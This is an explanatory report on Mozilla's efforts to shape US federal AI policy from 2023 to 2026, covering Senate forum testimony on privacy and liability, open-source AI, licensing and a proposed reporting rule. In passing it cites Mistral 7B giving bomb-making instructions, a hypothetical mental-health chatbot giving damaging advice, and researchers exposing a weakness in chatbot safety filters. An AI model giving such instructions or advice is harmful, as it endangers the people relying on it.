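# Mozilla and US Federal AI Policy, Including the Senate AI Insight Forums

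## Mozilla and the federal processes it addressed

Mozilla is the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox web browser. Since 2023 it has tried to influence US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Its leaders have spoken in the Senate, its policy staff have answered questions from federal agencies, and it has signed open letters to the White House and Congress. It wants companies to be held accountable for the harm their AI causes. It also wants the government to support open-source AI (AI whose code, trained parameters, data and documentation anyone may use, study, change and share) and to stop a few large firms from controlling the field.

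Mozilla's work on federal AI policy began under President Biden, whose Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set much of the federal agenda on AI, and continued under President Trump, who revoked that order in January 2025. Most of its submissions to either administration went into processes that did not require anyone to act on them.

### The organisation and its money

Mozilla is a group of organizations headed by the Mozilla Foundation, a charity. Mozilla states that the Foundation "owns and controls" businesses that fund its non-profit work. One of them, the Mozilla Corporation, makes Firefox. The OECD's *Mark Surman*, a profile of Mozilla's president, lists others: the companies behind the Thunderbird email program and a set of open-source tools for AI developers, and a fund that invests in start-ups.

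Surman has been Mozilla's most senior voice in Washington. He spoke at a Senate meeting in November 2023, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later published a list of speakers that gave his title as Executive Director. According to Mozilla, Udbhav Tiwari was its Director of Global Product Policy when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024. Jenn Taylor Hodges also speaks for the organisation on US policy, and Mozilla's *Behind the Manifesto* (2025), a review of the year's policy work, refers readers to her for the organisation's current priorities.

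Mozilla has a financial stake in federal AI policy. In March 2023 it put $30 million into Mozilla.ai, a start-up that works on making open-source models more trustworthy and easier to use, according to *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* (Surman, Bdeir et al., 2024). It launched its start-up fund, Mozilla Ventures, with another $35 million, of which about $4 million had gone into young companies by early 2024. These sums are small for the industry. The same paper puts the price of a top graphics chip at up to $30,000 and estimates that training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of them. At that price, the whole Mozilla.ai investment would have bought about one thousand. A company of that size has to build largely on models that others release, so it would lose a good deal if the federal government restricted their release.

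Mozilla has a much bigger stake in the payments it receives from Google for making Google the default search engine in Firefox. In Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*, Surman called Google "our biggest source of revenue" while describing Mozilla as one of Google's biggest critics. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, said in court in May 2025 that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the company's revenue and that the Google deal supplied about 85 per cent of that. Google therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total.

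The government's antitrust case against Google, in which Muhlheim was testifying, puts that income at risk. TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) recounts the case. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in 2020 over the deals that made Google the default search engine in Safari, Firefox and Android. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. In September 2025 he barred exclusive distribution contracts for search and the Gemini AI app for six years, but let Google keep paying browser makers for placement.

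The government has asked an appeals court to overturn the part of Mehta's decision that permits the payments. In August 2026 Mozilla filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone who is not a party to the case) warning that without the payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" (MediaPost, *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns*, 2026). Mozilla wants the court to affirm the decision on the payments (MLex, *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google*, 2026) and takes no side on the rest of the appeal. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

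Google's payments weaken Mozilla's claim to speak for internet users and not for an industry, though on most questions by less than the three-quarters figure might suggest. The payments have not kept Mozilla quiet about Google. Surman and colleagues point to a multi-year Mozilla campaign that preceded YouTube's decision in September 2023 to open data to civil society researchers, and much of what Mozilla wants from AI policy would help rivals of Google's closed models. But Mozilla and Google both oppose a ban on the payments. Mozilla's argument that a ban would kill off independent browsers may well be correct (Mehta accepted something close to it), but Mozilla is also arguing for its own survival.

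Something similar is true of open-source AI, though to a lesser degree, because Mozilla's companies gain if open models stay easy to get. But Mozilla's commitment to open source is some two decades older than those investments, so the $65 million seems a poor explanation for it.

### "Openness, competition and accountability"

Mozilla's later federal filings rely on the combination of openness, competition and accountability set out in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, which it published on 22 February 2024 as a draft for public comment. Openness means letting the public inspect, modify and reuse AI tools. Competition means a market that smaller firms and newcomers can enter, with the government enforcing competition law against the incumbents. Accountability means that a company is responsible for the harm its AI causes, whether by discriminating against people, misusing their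 data or operating unsafely.

The three do not rank equally. The paper updates *Creating Trustworthy AI* (2020), which centred on accountability and "agency", meaning people's control over their own experience online. Mozilla added openness and market access later, as means to those ends. It argues that when a few companies keep their models closed, fewer outsiders can study the systems, regulators see less, and a newcomer with a more responsible product has trouble reaching customers. Mozilla draws an analogy with the late 1990s, when Microsoft was close to monopolising web browsers. It credits Firefox, its open-source browser, with bringing back competition and raising privacy and security standards across the industry.

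The paper concedes that openness can fail to produce accountability, that open-source methods "do not inherently result in trustworthy AI", and that companies can capture them. Its example is Mistral 7B, which the French start-up Mistral released in September 2023. Researchers could test the model freely and soon found that it had no content moderation filters and would give instructions for making bombs. But Mistral's founder replied that safety was the job of whoever built applications on the model, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

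Mozilla has also changed the wording of its formula from time to time. Its statement to the Senate in November 2023 asked for policy built on "privacy, openness, and transparency". By March 2025, it was describing "openness, competition, and accountability" as "the backbone of responsible regulation", in a passage quoted in MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025). At the end of 2025, it described its work as centred on openness, competition and "user agency". Openness is in every version, and the wording alone is weak evidence of a policy change, since Mozilla was still asking for accountability in its 2025 filings.

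### What force each process has

Congress normally makes law through committees, each responsible for particular subjects. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties judged that AI did not fit within any single committee, so they set up a separate process alongside the committees. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and they held three briefings for senators that summer and nine AI Insight Forums in the autumn. The first forum was general, and the others covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, safeguards against AI risks, and national security.

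More than 150 people spoke, all by invitation. The senators moderated the sessions, which were closed to the public but open to any other senator. The public record therefore consists mostly of the speakers' written statements and a short summary of each Forum. Surman spoke on 8 November 2023, in the session on privacy and liability, and filed a written statement. The fifteen other listed speakers included the chief executive of Match Group, which runs dating apps, and the presidents of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, and the Consumer Technology Association.

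The Forums had no bill to consider, took no votes, and could not bind anyone. They led to a 31-page "roadmap", published in May 2024, in which the four senators mostly "encourage" committees to consider various measures. Speakers got some time with senators and a place in the published record. A committee hearing, such as the one where Tiwari testified, offers much the same, but the committee can then draft a bill and vote on it.

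In a request for information, an agency publishes questions that anyone may answer, but it does not have to reply or act on the responses. Mozilla has responded to such requests repeatedly. Mozilla (2024) answered the Energy Department's questions about a planned programme of AI for science and security, and in March 2025 it responded when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. Agencies have some control over the answers because they write the questions. In another request, the same White House office asked the public to identify rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, rejected that premise in its response.

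An executive order is a binding instruction from the president to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, but it reaches private companies only where an existing statute gives an agency power over them. A later president can cancel it with a signature. Executive Order 14110, which Surman and colleagues had called "a welcome move", lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it (NBC Washington, 2025).

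Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, rank below executive orders. Agency heads must comply with them, and Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, calls the current ones "binding safety guidance". The memoranda affect what the government requires of companies that sell it AI, but they may not affect other companies at all. The main memorandum of the Biden years was M-24-10, of March 2024, on how agencies may use AI. It was based on statute as well as on the president's order; a letter from a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), the civil liberties organisation, cites the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Revoking the order therefore did not revoke the memorandum, and President Trump separately directed OMB to revise it.

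Because of that instruction, the letter in Consumer Federation of America's *Veterans and Consumer Groups to White House* (2025), which Mozilla helped to issue, went to three White House advisers and to the acting director of OMB, who would have to carry out the revision. OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21, in April 2025.

A regulation binds private companies much as a statute does, so the procedure for making one is more demanding. An agency with authority from Congress to regulate a subject publishes a proposed rule and invites comments from anyone. It must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones before it issues a final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it doesn't. The government has no such duty to people who answer a request for information. Only one of Mozilla's AI filings in the table below was a comment on a proposed rule. It went to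 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls.

### Mozilla's interventions, 2023 to 2026

Several entries in the table are letters and statements made outside any official process. These take little effort to produce, and any influence they have comes from showing officials how many organisations agree. Mozilla (2024) welcomed a report on AI by a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives. A year later it joined more than 250 organisations in a letter that the advocacy group Demand Progress organised to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

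Mozilla's partners in these coalitions have varied considerably. In January 2025 it joined with veterans' and consumer groups. In July 2026 it was among 32 technology companies and industry organisations that signed a statement supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The signatories listed in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) include Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two years earlier, Mozilla had complained in a paper that big technology companies were "vilifying" open approaches, and had described their investments in firms like OpenAI as a way to control the field. In July 2026 Mozilla also published its own survey of open-source AI, *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

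| Date | What Mozilla did | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Issued the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, with more than 1,800 signatories | Public statement |
| 8 November 2023 | Surman spoke on privacy and liability and filed a written statement | AI Insight Forum |
| 22 February 2024 | Published *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI* | Policy paper |
| March 2024 | Commented to the Commerce Department on open model weights | Request for comment |
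| July 2024 | Tiwari testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on privacy and AI | Committee hearing |
| October 2024 | Commented to BIS on reporting by developers of advanced AI | Proposed rule |
| November 2024 | Answered the Energy Department on AI for science and security | Request for information |
| 17 December 2024 | Welcomed the House AI Task Force report | Public statement |
| 30 January 2025 | Wrote to the White House and OMB about safeguards on agencies' use of AI | Open letter |
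| March 2025 | Responded to the White House on the AI Action Plan | Request for information |
| May 2025 | Muhlheim testified on remedies in the Google search case | Federal court |
| Late 2025 | Signed a letter to Congress on state AI laws and the defence spending bill | Open letter |
| December 2025 | Spoke at a briefing for the Congressional AI Caucus | Informal briefing |
| 24 July 2026 | Signed the joint statement on open-weight models | Public statement |
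| July 2026, updated September | Published *The State of Open Source AI* | Research report |
| August 2026 | Filed an amicus brief on Google's search payments | Federal appeals court |

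## Accountability: privacy and liability in Mozilla's evidence to the Senate

The sixth AI Insight Forum, on the afternoon of 8 November 2023, dealt with privacy and with liability, the legal duty to pay for harm. Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, split the session into an hour on privacy, which he led with Senator Todd Young, and an hour on liability, which Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds led. The sixteen speakers had at most about seven minutes each. They included the heads of the American Psychological Association, a retail workers' union and the racial justice group Color of Change.

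Mozilla also had a looser connection to the first forum, on 13 September. Deborah Raji, whom the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group lists as "Researcher, U.C. Berkeley, and Fellow, Mozilla", attended alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. She and Surman are the only people with a Mozilla title on the group's lists for the nine forums. Raji probably attended as a researcher rather than as Mozilla's representative, so Surman's submission is the source for Mozilla's own position.

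In *AI Insight Forum*, Surman (2023) recommended that Congress encourage openness and transparency in AI, distribute liability among the companies that build and deploy it, pass a privacy law, and invest in privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), methods of using data while exposing less of it. He wanted binding rules but warned that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into gatekeepers.

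### The case for a privacy law

Surman's privacy argument begins with competition among AI developers. Large models need vast amounts of data, and proprietary and personal data give a developer an advantage because rivals can't easily get them. This gives social media companies a reason to collect more data from their users, and data brokers a reason to gather more to sell to developers. Eight months later, Tiwari (2024) made the same point to the Senate Commerce Committee in *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, saying that companies would try to create "data moats" to keep competitors out.

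The next premise is that American law does little to limit this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for obtaining personal data that it could use to train AI. Most of the US has no such requirement. The official record of Tiwari's hearing, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), includes an example. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the senators that Meta had notified its European users that it would train AI on their public posts, but had sent American users no such notice. This supports Surman's contrast between the two systems, but it also suggests that a legal-basis rule can demand less than it appears to, since notifying people of a practice is a good deal weaker than asking for their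 permission.

If both premises hold, a company that collects less data than the law allows puts itself at a disadvantage, and voluntary restraint probably won't last. Surman called this "a race to the bottom" and concluded that Congress should bind all companies at once. He named the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bill Mozilla had endorsed in 2022. According to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), it had cleared a House committee that year with overwhelming support from both parties. Lewis, who runs the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told the forum that the bill would limit companies to using the personal data they needed, let people see, correct and delete data about themselves, and require companies to audit their systems for unlawful bias. Until Congress acted, Surman wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, to continue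 pursuing its own privacy rules.

A law of this kind restricts what developers may do with data but doesn't give them another way to build good models. Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) can provide one. A developer can train a model on people's own devices, encrypt the data, or obscure it so that nobody can work out whom it describes. Tiwari's example was Firefox's translation feature, which runs on the user's device, so neither Mozilla nor anyone else receives the text of the page. Surman argued that developing more such methods would take significant resources and that the government should supply much of the money.

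The sharpest disagreement at the forum came from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. In his *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"* (2023), Castro argued that AI creates no fundamentally new privacy problems and that fears about new technologies usually fade when most of the predicted harms fail to appear. Like Mozilla, he wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law and public money for research on privacy-enhancing technologies, but they disagreed about what the law should contain. Castro wanted a right to opt out of data collection and no privacy rules specific to AI, while Surman wanted informed consent and data requirements tailored to AI systems. Castro's point about past fears does little to weaken Surman's argument, which depends only on AI making personal data more valuable to companies. Castro himself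 accepted that AI may make some existing privacy problems worse.

Surman's argument is weaker on data that companies have already used. He asked how people could object once a developer had "irreversibly" trained a model on their data, and his only answer was that privacy legislation, FTC enforcement and AI-specific rules were the first steps. Lewis was more hopeful and described a right to deletion as an especially powerful tool for AI. It is hard to see how that right would be so powerful if deleting a record from a database leaves the trained model unchanged.

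### Data minimisation

In his testimony of 11 July 2024, Tiwari put data minimisation at the centre of the proposed law. Under this rule, a company may collect and use only the data it needs for a specific purpose. This moves the work of protecting privacy to the company from individuals, who would otherwise have to read policies and refuse requests. Tiwari said that for AI, the rule means asking people for explicit consent before training on their personal data and designing systems with privacy in mind from the start. In written answers after the hearing, he added that people should be able to opt out at any time if a company had not obtained their consent initially. This fallback is in tension with the demand for prior consent, because a company that can rely on an opt-out has less reason to ask.

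The rule's effect on AI companies would depend on what counts as a purpose. A shop delivering a parcel needs the customer's address but not their medical history, whereas a developer training a general-purpose chatbot could argue that it needs almost any text. Tiwari did not specify in his testimony how narrowly a company would have to define its purpose, and a broad definition would allow most of the data collection that worried him.

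Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, which represents small software companies, told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that a strict definition of minimisation could cut AI developers off from the large datasets they need. He also cited a 2018 study that found a drop of more than 50 per cent in venture capital investment in European technology businesses shortly after GDPR took effect. Tiwari argued that clear national rules would instead help small firms in the US, since large ones can better afford to comply with many different state laws and fight long court cases. The study covers a short period and the whole of GDPR, so it can't show what minimisation alone would do, but Tiwari offered no measurements to support his own prediction. Mozilla made a better case that a privacy law would protect people than that it would help small companies compete.

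The hearing also showed that people who agreed on "a privacy law" disagreed about what it should contain. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, said he supported a national standard. But he opposed the bill under discussion, the American Privacy Rights Act, because he thought it gave the FTC too much power and regulated algorithms under the guise of civil rights. Mozilla wanted a stronger FTC and more protection against discrimination by algorithms, so Cruz was objecting to provisions close to those Mozilla most wanted.

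### Who pays when a chatbot does harm

Surman used a hypothetical case to raise the question of whether an AI lab or a company that adapts its model should be liable for harm. In his example, a mental-health services company takes a pre-trained model from a leading AI lab and fine-tunes it, or trains it further for a particular use. The company then offers the model as a chatbot, which gives a user advice that damages their mental health.

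One way to assign liability is to ask who caused the harm. If the chatbot invented a fact about a medicine, the model probably already tended to make things up when the lab released it, which points to the lab. If the chatbot instead learned bad advice from the company's fine-tuning material, the company is at fault. Often nobody will be able to tell which happened. Surman conceded that tracing harm to its root cause in transformers, the type of model behind current chatbots, will require technical advances. He tied liability to openness because outsiders have a better chance of finding the cause if they can examine the model, the code and the data.

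Liability could also depend on who could best have prevented the harm. The lab controls the original training, and Surman thought it would usually be much better placed to reduce invented facts and built-in prejudice. The company knows that its users are in distress, and it can have clinicians test the chatbot and hand difficult conversations to a person. Cause and prevention can therefore point to different parties. For example, an invented fact may originate in the lab's model even though the company would have caught it with a few days of clinical testing. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Miller that most speakers favoured holding liable whoever was best placed to take reasonable steps to avoid the harm. Surman thought both cause and prevention mattered, but he didn't say which should prevail when they conflict.

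He was much clearer that the law should not regulate deployers alone. The mental-health company can't retrain the lab's model. If only the company has to pay, the lab has little financial reason to fix a fault that will appear in every other product built on the same model.

Castro disagreed and wanted liability to fall on "operators", his word for deployers, because they make the most important decisions about how an application affects people. A developer whose model is used in everything from customer service to healthcare can't foresee the risks of each use. This is a good argument about risks that depend on the setting, such as letting a chatbot advise someone in a crisis, but it doesn't cover faults that every user of the model inherits. Castro might answer that deployers can insist on better models, or on compensation, in their contracts with developers. But Mackenzie Arnold of the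 Legal Priorities Project, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), expected a few powerful developers to use their contracts to push liability on to smaller customers, and wanted Congress to limit such clauses. Arnold and Surman seem to have the stronger argument, given how few companies make the leading models.

However, spreading liability among companies creates a problem for the injured person. Domnick, president of the trial lawyers' association, warned that developers and deployers would sign contracts creating a "legally complicated web of liabilities" that victims could hardly decipher. In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde pointed out that in 47 states a person who alleges a design defect has to prove it. The chatbot's user would have to show which company was at fault without access to either company's systems.

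Surman wanted regulation to help people discover and report harm, to trace its causes, and to hold those responsible to account for "fixing or not fixing" them. That might well produce a safer chatbot, but it doesn't settle who compensates the user, or whether the user must prove carelessness or only harm.

Arnold had a more practical answer, the old legal device of joint and several liability. Suppose a court sets the damage at $1 million and finds the lab 70 per cent responsible and the company 30 per cent. If each party owed only its own share, the user would have to pursue both to recover everything, and could get no more than $300,000 from the company. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $1 million from either one, which must then recover the other's share itself. The cost is still divided, as Mozilla wanted, but the businesses have to divide it. Congress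 could add this to Surman's scheme without changing his other proposals, except perhaps his treatment of open source.

By Miller's account, most of the liability hour concerned Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for content from other people. Arnold, Domnick and Lewis all thought that generative AI should not have this shield, while Castro wanted Congress to extend it to some AI-generated content. Surman's submission doesn't mention Section 230. The omission matters because a broad shield could leave the chatbot's user with no claim against anyone, however carefully Congress had distributed liability.

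### Proportionate liability for open source

Surman said that open-source developers should also act responsibly and reduce the risks of what they release, but that liability should be "proportionate" so that fear of lawsuits doesn't paralyse public-interest and community projects. He thought paralysing them would also harm others, since researchers had used open-source models to develop a way of testing the safety filters of popular proprietary chatbots, and had exposed a weakness in the filters.

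Joint and several liability would be hard on such projects. If the mental-health company had built its chatbot on a small non-profit's model and then gone bankrupt, the non-profit could have to pay all the damages. A cap on what small developers owe would protect it, but part of the loss would then fall on the injured user.

The more serious objection is that companies would exploit lighter treatment of open models. Arnold asked Congress to consider making developers strictly liable (liable even if they were not careless) when criminals misuse a model after its weights (trained parameters) have been stolen or the developer has published them. If developers were liable only for stolen weights, they could escape liability by publishing them, since "what has been published openly can’t be stolen". They could also avoid the cost of security and get credit for openness.

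Surman had anticipated some of this, warning that many actors use openness "as a facade", that not everything labelled "open" deserves the label, and that openness is a matter of degree. He argued that a small non-profit research organisation is in a different position to comply with regulation than a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy. Arnold similarly suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers and leaving out smaller, decentralised open-source projects.

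This deals with the large company that publishes its weights to escape liability, but not with developers that are neither non-profits nor technology giants. The venture that released Mistral 7B, Mozilla's own example of a careless release, was one of these. A developer's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Surman told Miller that AI did carry future security risks but that attaching them to open source was a "red herring", because many people looking at a system will find and fix its flaws. That is a fair point about finding flaws, but it doesn't answer Arnold's worry that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its weights are public.

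### The roadmap and the law by late 2026

The senators' roadmap of May 2024 covers all four of Surman's subjects, with very different degrees of commitment.

| Surman's recommendation | Roadmap, May 2024 | What the roadmap leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage openness and transparency | Committees should consider transparency requirements and investigate how closed and open-source releases differ | Any incentive for openness |
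| Distribute liability | Committees should consider whether developers, deployers and end users need new or clearer standards | How to divide liability among them |
| Pass a privacy law | The senators support a strong, comprehensive federal law covering data minimisation, security, consumer rights, consent and data brokers | A named bill, and interim rules from the FTC |
| Invest in PETs | Committees should explore "appropriate incentives" for research and development | An amount of money |

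The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group came closest to Mozilla's position on privacy, but Castro and Lewis had also asked for a federal privacy law, so there is no good reason to credit Mozilla in particular. On liability, the group at least considered developers and did not adopt Castro's preference for focusing on deployers. It went less far than Surman on training data, because it wanted to reduce the use of "non-public personal information" in AI systems, which does not protect people whose data a developer has scraped from public websites.

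Congress has since passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor a general law on AI liability. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. Tiwari had supported the act's goals, but it does not cover the developers of the models used to generate such images.

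Without a federal law, the debate has moved to preemption, or whether the federal government should stop states from making their own laws. At the forum, Castro had wanted a federal privacy law to override state laws, while Arnold and Domnick had wanted Congress to preserve them. Tiwari told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in a written answer that Mozilla supports strong state laws and sees no contradiction between them and a strong federal standard. In its priorities for 2025 and 2026, Mozilla again asked for a federal law and said that states should meanwhile "fill the gap". Its signature on the late-2025 letter against a ban on state AI laws is consistent with that. Mozilla has been less clear about what should happen to state privacy laws if Congress passes a strong federal one. In the same written answer to the committee, Tiwari complained that a patchwork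 of state laws raises costs and favours large incumbents, which is the usual argument for preemption.

The federal government has pushed to preempt state AI laws without a statute, as recounted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14365 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC, which Surman had wanted to write privacy rules, sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By then Colorado had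 replaced its act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting) but would let them keep rules for deployers and users. In those areas, states could regulate deployers more freely than developers, the imbalance Surman objected to in 2023, although federal duties on developers might offset it. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 that it should set a floor, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. A floor would fit Mozilla's wish for strong state and federal laws, but companies would still face different rules in different states, with costs that Tiwari said small firms can least afford.

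## Openness and competition: the rules on developers that Mozilla opposed and accepted

Mozilla's worry about costs for small firms also shaped its responses to federal rules on who may build and release AI models. It opposed government licences for developers and export controls on open models. It accepted that developers of the largest models should report to the government, but wanted the reporting rules to suit open-source projects.

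### What Mozilla means by "open"

The term "open source" comes from software, but an AI model is more than code. So in February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts to work out what the term should cover. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) sets out the resulting framework. Surman co-wrote it, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, published a later version in 2026.

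The framework divides a model into datasets, code and weights, each of which can have documentation, safeguards and licences. A working system also includes the hardware that runs the model and the product that people use, such as a chat window with content filters. A developer can open each part fully, partly or not at all. For access to the model, Basdevant and colleagues cite a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open.

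Anyone can download Mistral 7B's weights, run them on their own computer and train them further. A hospital could therefore build a product on the model without paying Mistral or sending it any patient records. But Mistral did not release the training data, so the hospital could not check whether Mistral had trained the model on copyrighted books or another hospital's records.

Mozilla wants openness to serve both competition and accountability, but open weights alone do much more for competition. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI does not need the training data if it has the weights and a permissive licence, while a regulator looking for the source of a bias probably needs the data and documentation as well.

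In Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, Surman described openness as "a gradient rather than a binary" and said the framework deliberately doesn't prescribe one correct level for every system. The framework is useful for comparing releases, but less useful to a legislator who wants to regulate open models more lightly and must define which ones qualify. When Mozilla advised federal agencies on this question in 2024, it pointed them to the Open Source Initiative's definition, which a model either meets or doesn't.

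The framework also treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its filters and the setting in which people use it. This is sensible, since the same model can run a nurse-advice line or a telephone scam. But it doesn't obviously favour open weights, because a company that offers a model only through its own website controls the filters as well as the model, while anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters.

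### Why licensing would protect incumbents

Mozilla's argument against licensing is mostly about fixed costs. If a licence required $2 million of testing and legal work, for example, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02 per cent of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 40 per cent. A volunteer project might have no revenue and nobody with the authority to apply. The licence would shield large companies from competition even if the regulator treated every applicant alike.

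Open components have the opposite effect, because a start-up that can download a capable model doesn't have to pay to train one. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, an essay of 7 November 2023, makes this point with Linux and Firefox as examples. It also quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warned that licensing large language models would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks".

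A government could answer much of the fixed-cost argument by licensing only the largest models, since a company that can afford to train one can afford the paperwork. But if the licence stopped companies like Meta from releasing their weights, small developers would lose the models they build on. This seems a better argument than the fixed-cost one, but it is about restricting releases, so it might not apply to a licence that covered only safety testing.

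Free model weights also only partly achieve what Mozilla wants for competition. Basdevant and colleagues point out that adapting a large model to a specialised field can require substantial investment in graphics chips, so openness does not necessarily weaken the dominance of well-resourced labs. A start-up that doesn't have to pay to train a model still has to rent computers, often from a company it hopes to compete with.

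### Executive Order 14110 and the "third way"

Mozilla responded mostly favourably to Executive Order 14110. In the November 2023 essay, it welcomed the order's attention to present harms and its call for the FTC to promote competition. Mozilla was less happy with the UK's AI Safety Summit, held the same week, where it saw too much faith in self-regulation and some interest in licensing. The "third way" in the essay's title lay between unbridled optimism about AI and fear of extinction, and combined open markets, open source, and regulation that holds companies accountable for harm.

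In his written statement for the Senate forum the next day, Surman complained that the order did not address the role of open source. Taken literally, this was wrong, because Section 4.6 directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on the "potential risks, benefits, other implications" of powerful models with widely available weights, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which ran the consultation for the department. Mozilla had praised that provision in its essay a day earlier.

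Surman's complaint is fairer if he meant that the order gave open source no role. The competition section (Federal Register, 2023) told agencies to address concentrated control of key inputs, stop unlawful collusion and create opportunities for small businesses, but it did not mention open models as a way to do any of this. Mozilla's March 2024 filing in the consultation defended open model weights and warned against export controls on them.

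### The reporting rule

Executive Order 14110 also told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their work, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry this out. According to the Federal Register (2024), developers would have to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Owners of computing clusters would have to report any cluster that had sufficiently fast connections between its machines and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days, though real training would take longer because it uses only part of a cluster's peak capacity.

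Every quarter, these developers and owners would tell BIS about any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then send them questions to answer within 30 days, including who held the model's weights, how the developer protected them, and what the results were of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. BIS would keep the answers confidential. It estimated that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the thresholds.

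*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) explained that this modest rule mattered because BIS would choose what to ask AI labs, and a company that did not comply could face civil or criminal penalties. Labs already gave the government some safety information voluntarily, but they chose what to share and when.

Mozilla did not oppose mandatory reporting, but in its comments to BIS it asked for guidance on projects that have no owner and whose contributors live all over the world. Its example was an American programmer who contributes in their free time to an open-source model that eventually crosses the threshold. The programmer may not know who started the project or what its next steps are, and has no control over it. The question was whether this programmer would have to report anything.

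The proposed rule was unclear on this point. It applied to individual US citizens as well as companies, and it defined "company" to include "any other organized group of persons". The duty fell on whoever conducted the training run, so someone who had only contributed code would probably be exempt. But BIS did not explain who conducts a run when volunteers share the work. This was unlikely to matter in 2024, because hardly any volunteer project could have obtained that much computing power.

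Mozilla also wanted BIS to review its thresholds every six months. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold meant for a few giant labs gradually covers smaller developers too. Mozilla seems to have assumed that the reviews would lead BIS to raise the thresholds, but BIS could also lower them if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

Finally, Mozilla asked for a definition of "planned". A start-up might discuss a large training run it cannot afford, and Mozilla thought reporting such ideas would waste everyone's time.

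Mozilla suggested that BIS add questions about training data and about red-team tests for bias, because the answers could inform later policy on AI's effects on society. But the answers would be confidential, so officials would have learned what was in the data while outside researchers and the people whose data it was would not.

Anthropic and OpenAI also asked for changes without objecting to mandatory reporting. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless the next administration dropped it. BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order, and the proposal appears to have gone no further.

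The federal government now relies on voluntary co-operation. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain advanced models before other trusted partners get access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing", as quoted in NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Mozilla therefore avoided the licensing it opposed, but the reporting it had accepted disappeared too. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

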